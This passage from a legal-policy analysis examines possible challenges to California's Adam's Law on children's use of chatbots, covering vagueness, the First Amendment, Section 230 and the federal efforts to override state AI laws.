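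Vagueness is a separate objection, because a law must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. The design code faced the same objection over requirements that depended on possible detriment to a child. The drafters of Adam's Law deleted a provision that was clearly open to this challenge, the general duty not to pose an unreasonable risk, but the phrase "disproportionate to the context" could still be challenged as vague. If a court struck out the item containing that phrase, a severability clause would keep the rest of the law in force.

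Meta, TikTok and Google each sued in November 2026 over AB 1709, a California law signed alongside Adam's Law. AB 1709 bars social media platforms from giving children under 16 features such as personalised feeds. Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship* reports that the companies rely on the First Amendment and on Section 230, a federal law that protects websites. A ruling in those cases would not decide whether Adam's Law stands, but lawyers on both sides of a chatbot case would cite it. AB 1709 is also easier to challenge over access, because it takes a feature away from younger teenagers, while Adam's Law lets a parent relax its time and memory limits.

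The natural time to ask a judge to block Adam's Law is the first half of 2027, before its main duties begin. OpenAI would find it awkward to sue after publicly supporting the bill. Trade associations often bring such cases, and several opposed SB 1119.

### Section 230

Section 230, enacted in 1996, bars treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A person defamed in an online forum can therefore sue the author of the post but usually not the forum. The section also overrides conflicting state laws, so it is a possible defence against Adam's Law as well as against families' lawsuits.

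It fits chatbots badly, because ChatGPT composes its replies rather than passing on a stranger's post, so the information comes at least partly from OpenAI's own system. A company could argue that the user who wrote the prompt and the people who wrote the training text supplied the information, but a reply that no one had written before is hard to attribute to any of them. The argument is a little stronger for role-play services whose users invent the characters. If a user writes a cruel character, the service did not write that description, though its model still writes everything the character says.

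Even companies that host other people's posts have been losing this argument when plaintiffs challenge the design of the service. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's claims over Instagram proceed because the alleged harm came from the platform's design, not the content it published (Law360, *Mealey's Cyber Tech & E-Commerce*, 2026). In August, a New Mexico court ruled that Section 230 does not protect product design, algorithms and engagement features (Crowell & Moring, *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, 2026). The same month, three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously rejected claims by Meta and TikTok that Section 230 made them immune from thousands of lawsuits over social media addiction (Ars Technica, *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial*, 2026).

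These rulings do not concern chatbots, and the Supreme Court has not settled how far the design argument goes. Even if the Court sided with the platforms, a chatbot company would still have to show that someone else had provided its chatbot's words. Section 230 is therefore a weaker threat to Adam's Law than the First Amendment.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal from a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. A compromise offered shortly before the vote would have shortened the period and exempted laws on children's online safety, but only if they did not place an undue burden on AI systems. An operator could have argued that audits, age checks or a two-hour limit imposed such a burden, so the exemption might have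 given Adam's Law little protection in practice.

Then, in December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws. The draft could not override state child safety laws that were otherwise lawful.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The exception in this order limits what the advisers may propose to Congress, but it does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law, for example on the ground that the law violates the First Amendment or burdens trade between states. By spring 2026, the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were both challenging Colorado's AI law, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). Colorado's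 law was mainly about discrimination by automated systems, which made it a much easier political target than a child-safety law named after a child who died.

A federal statute's effect on Adam's Law would depend on how Congress worded the exception. If it exempted any state law meant to protect children, nearly all of Adam's Law would remain in force. If it exempted only rules on particular harms, such as sexual content or self-harm, companies would argue that the statute overrode California's limits on memory, flattery and time. Congress could also set its own standard for children and forbid states to exceed it, which would be the most effective way to weaken California's rules while claiming to protect children.

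The exception also has political support that the rest of state AI regulation lacks. Most of the attorneys general who sued OpenAI in 2026 are Republicans, and they emphasise harm to children in their complaints. A Republican in Congress who voted to override state laws on children's chatbots would be opposing prosecutors from their own party.
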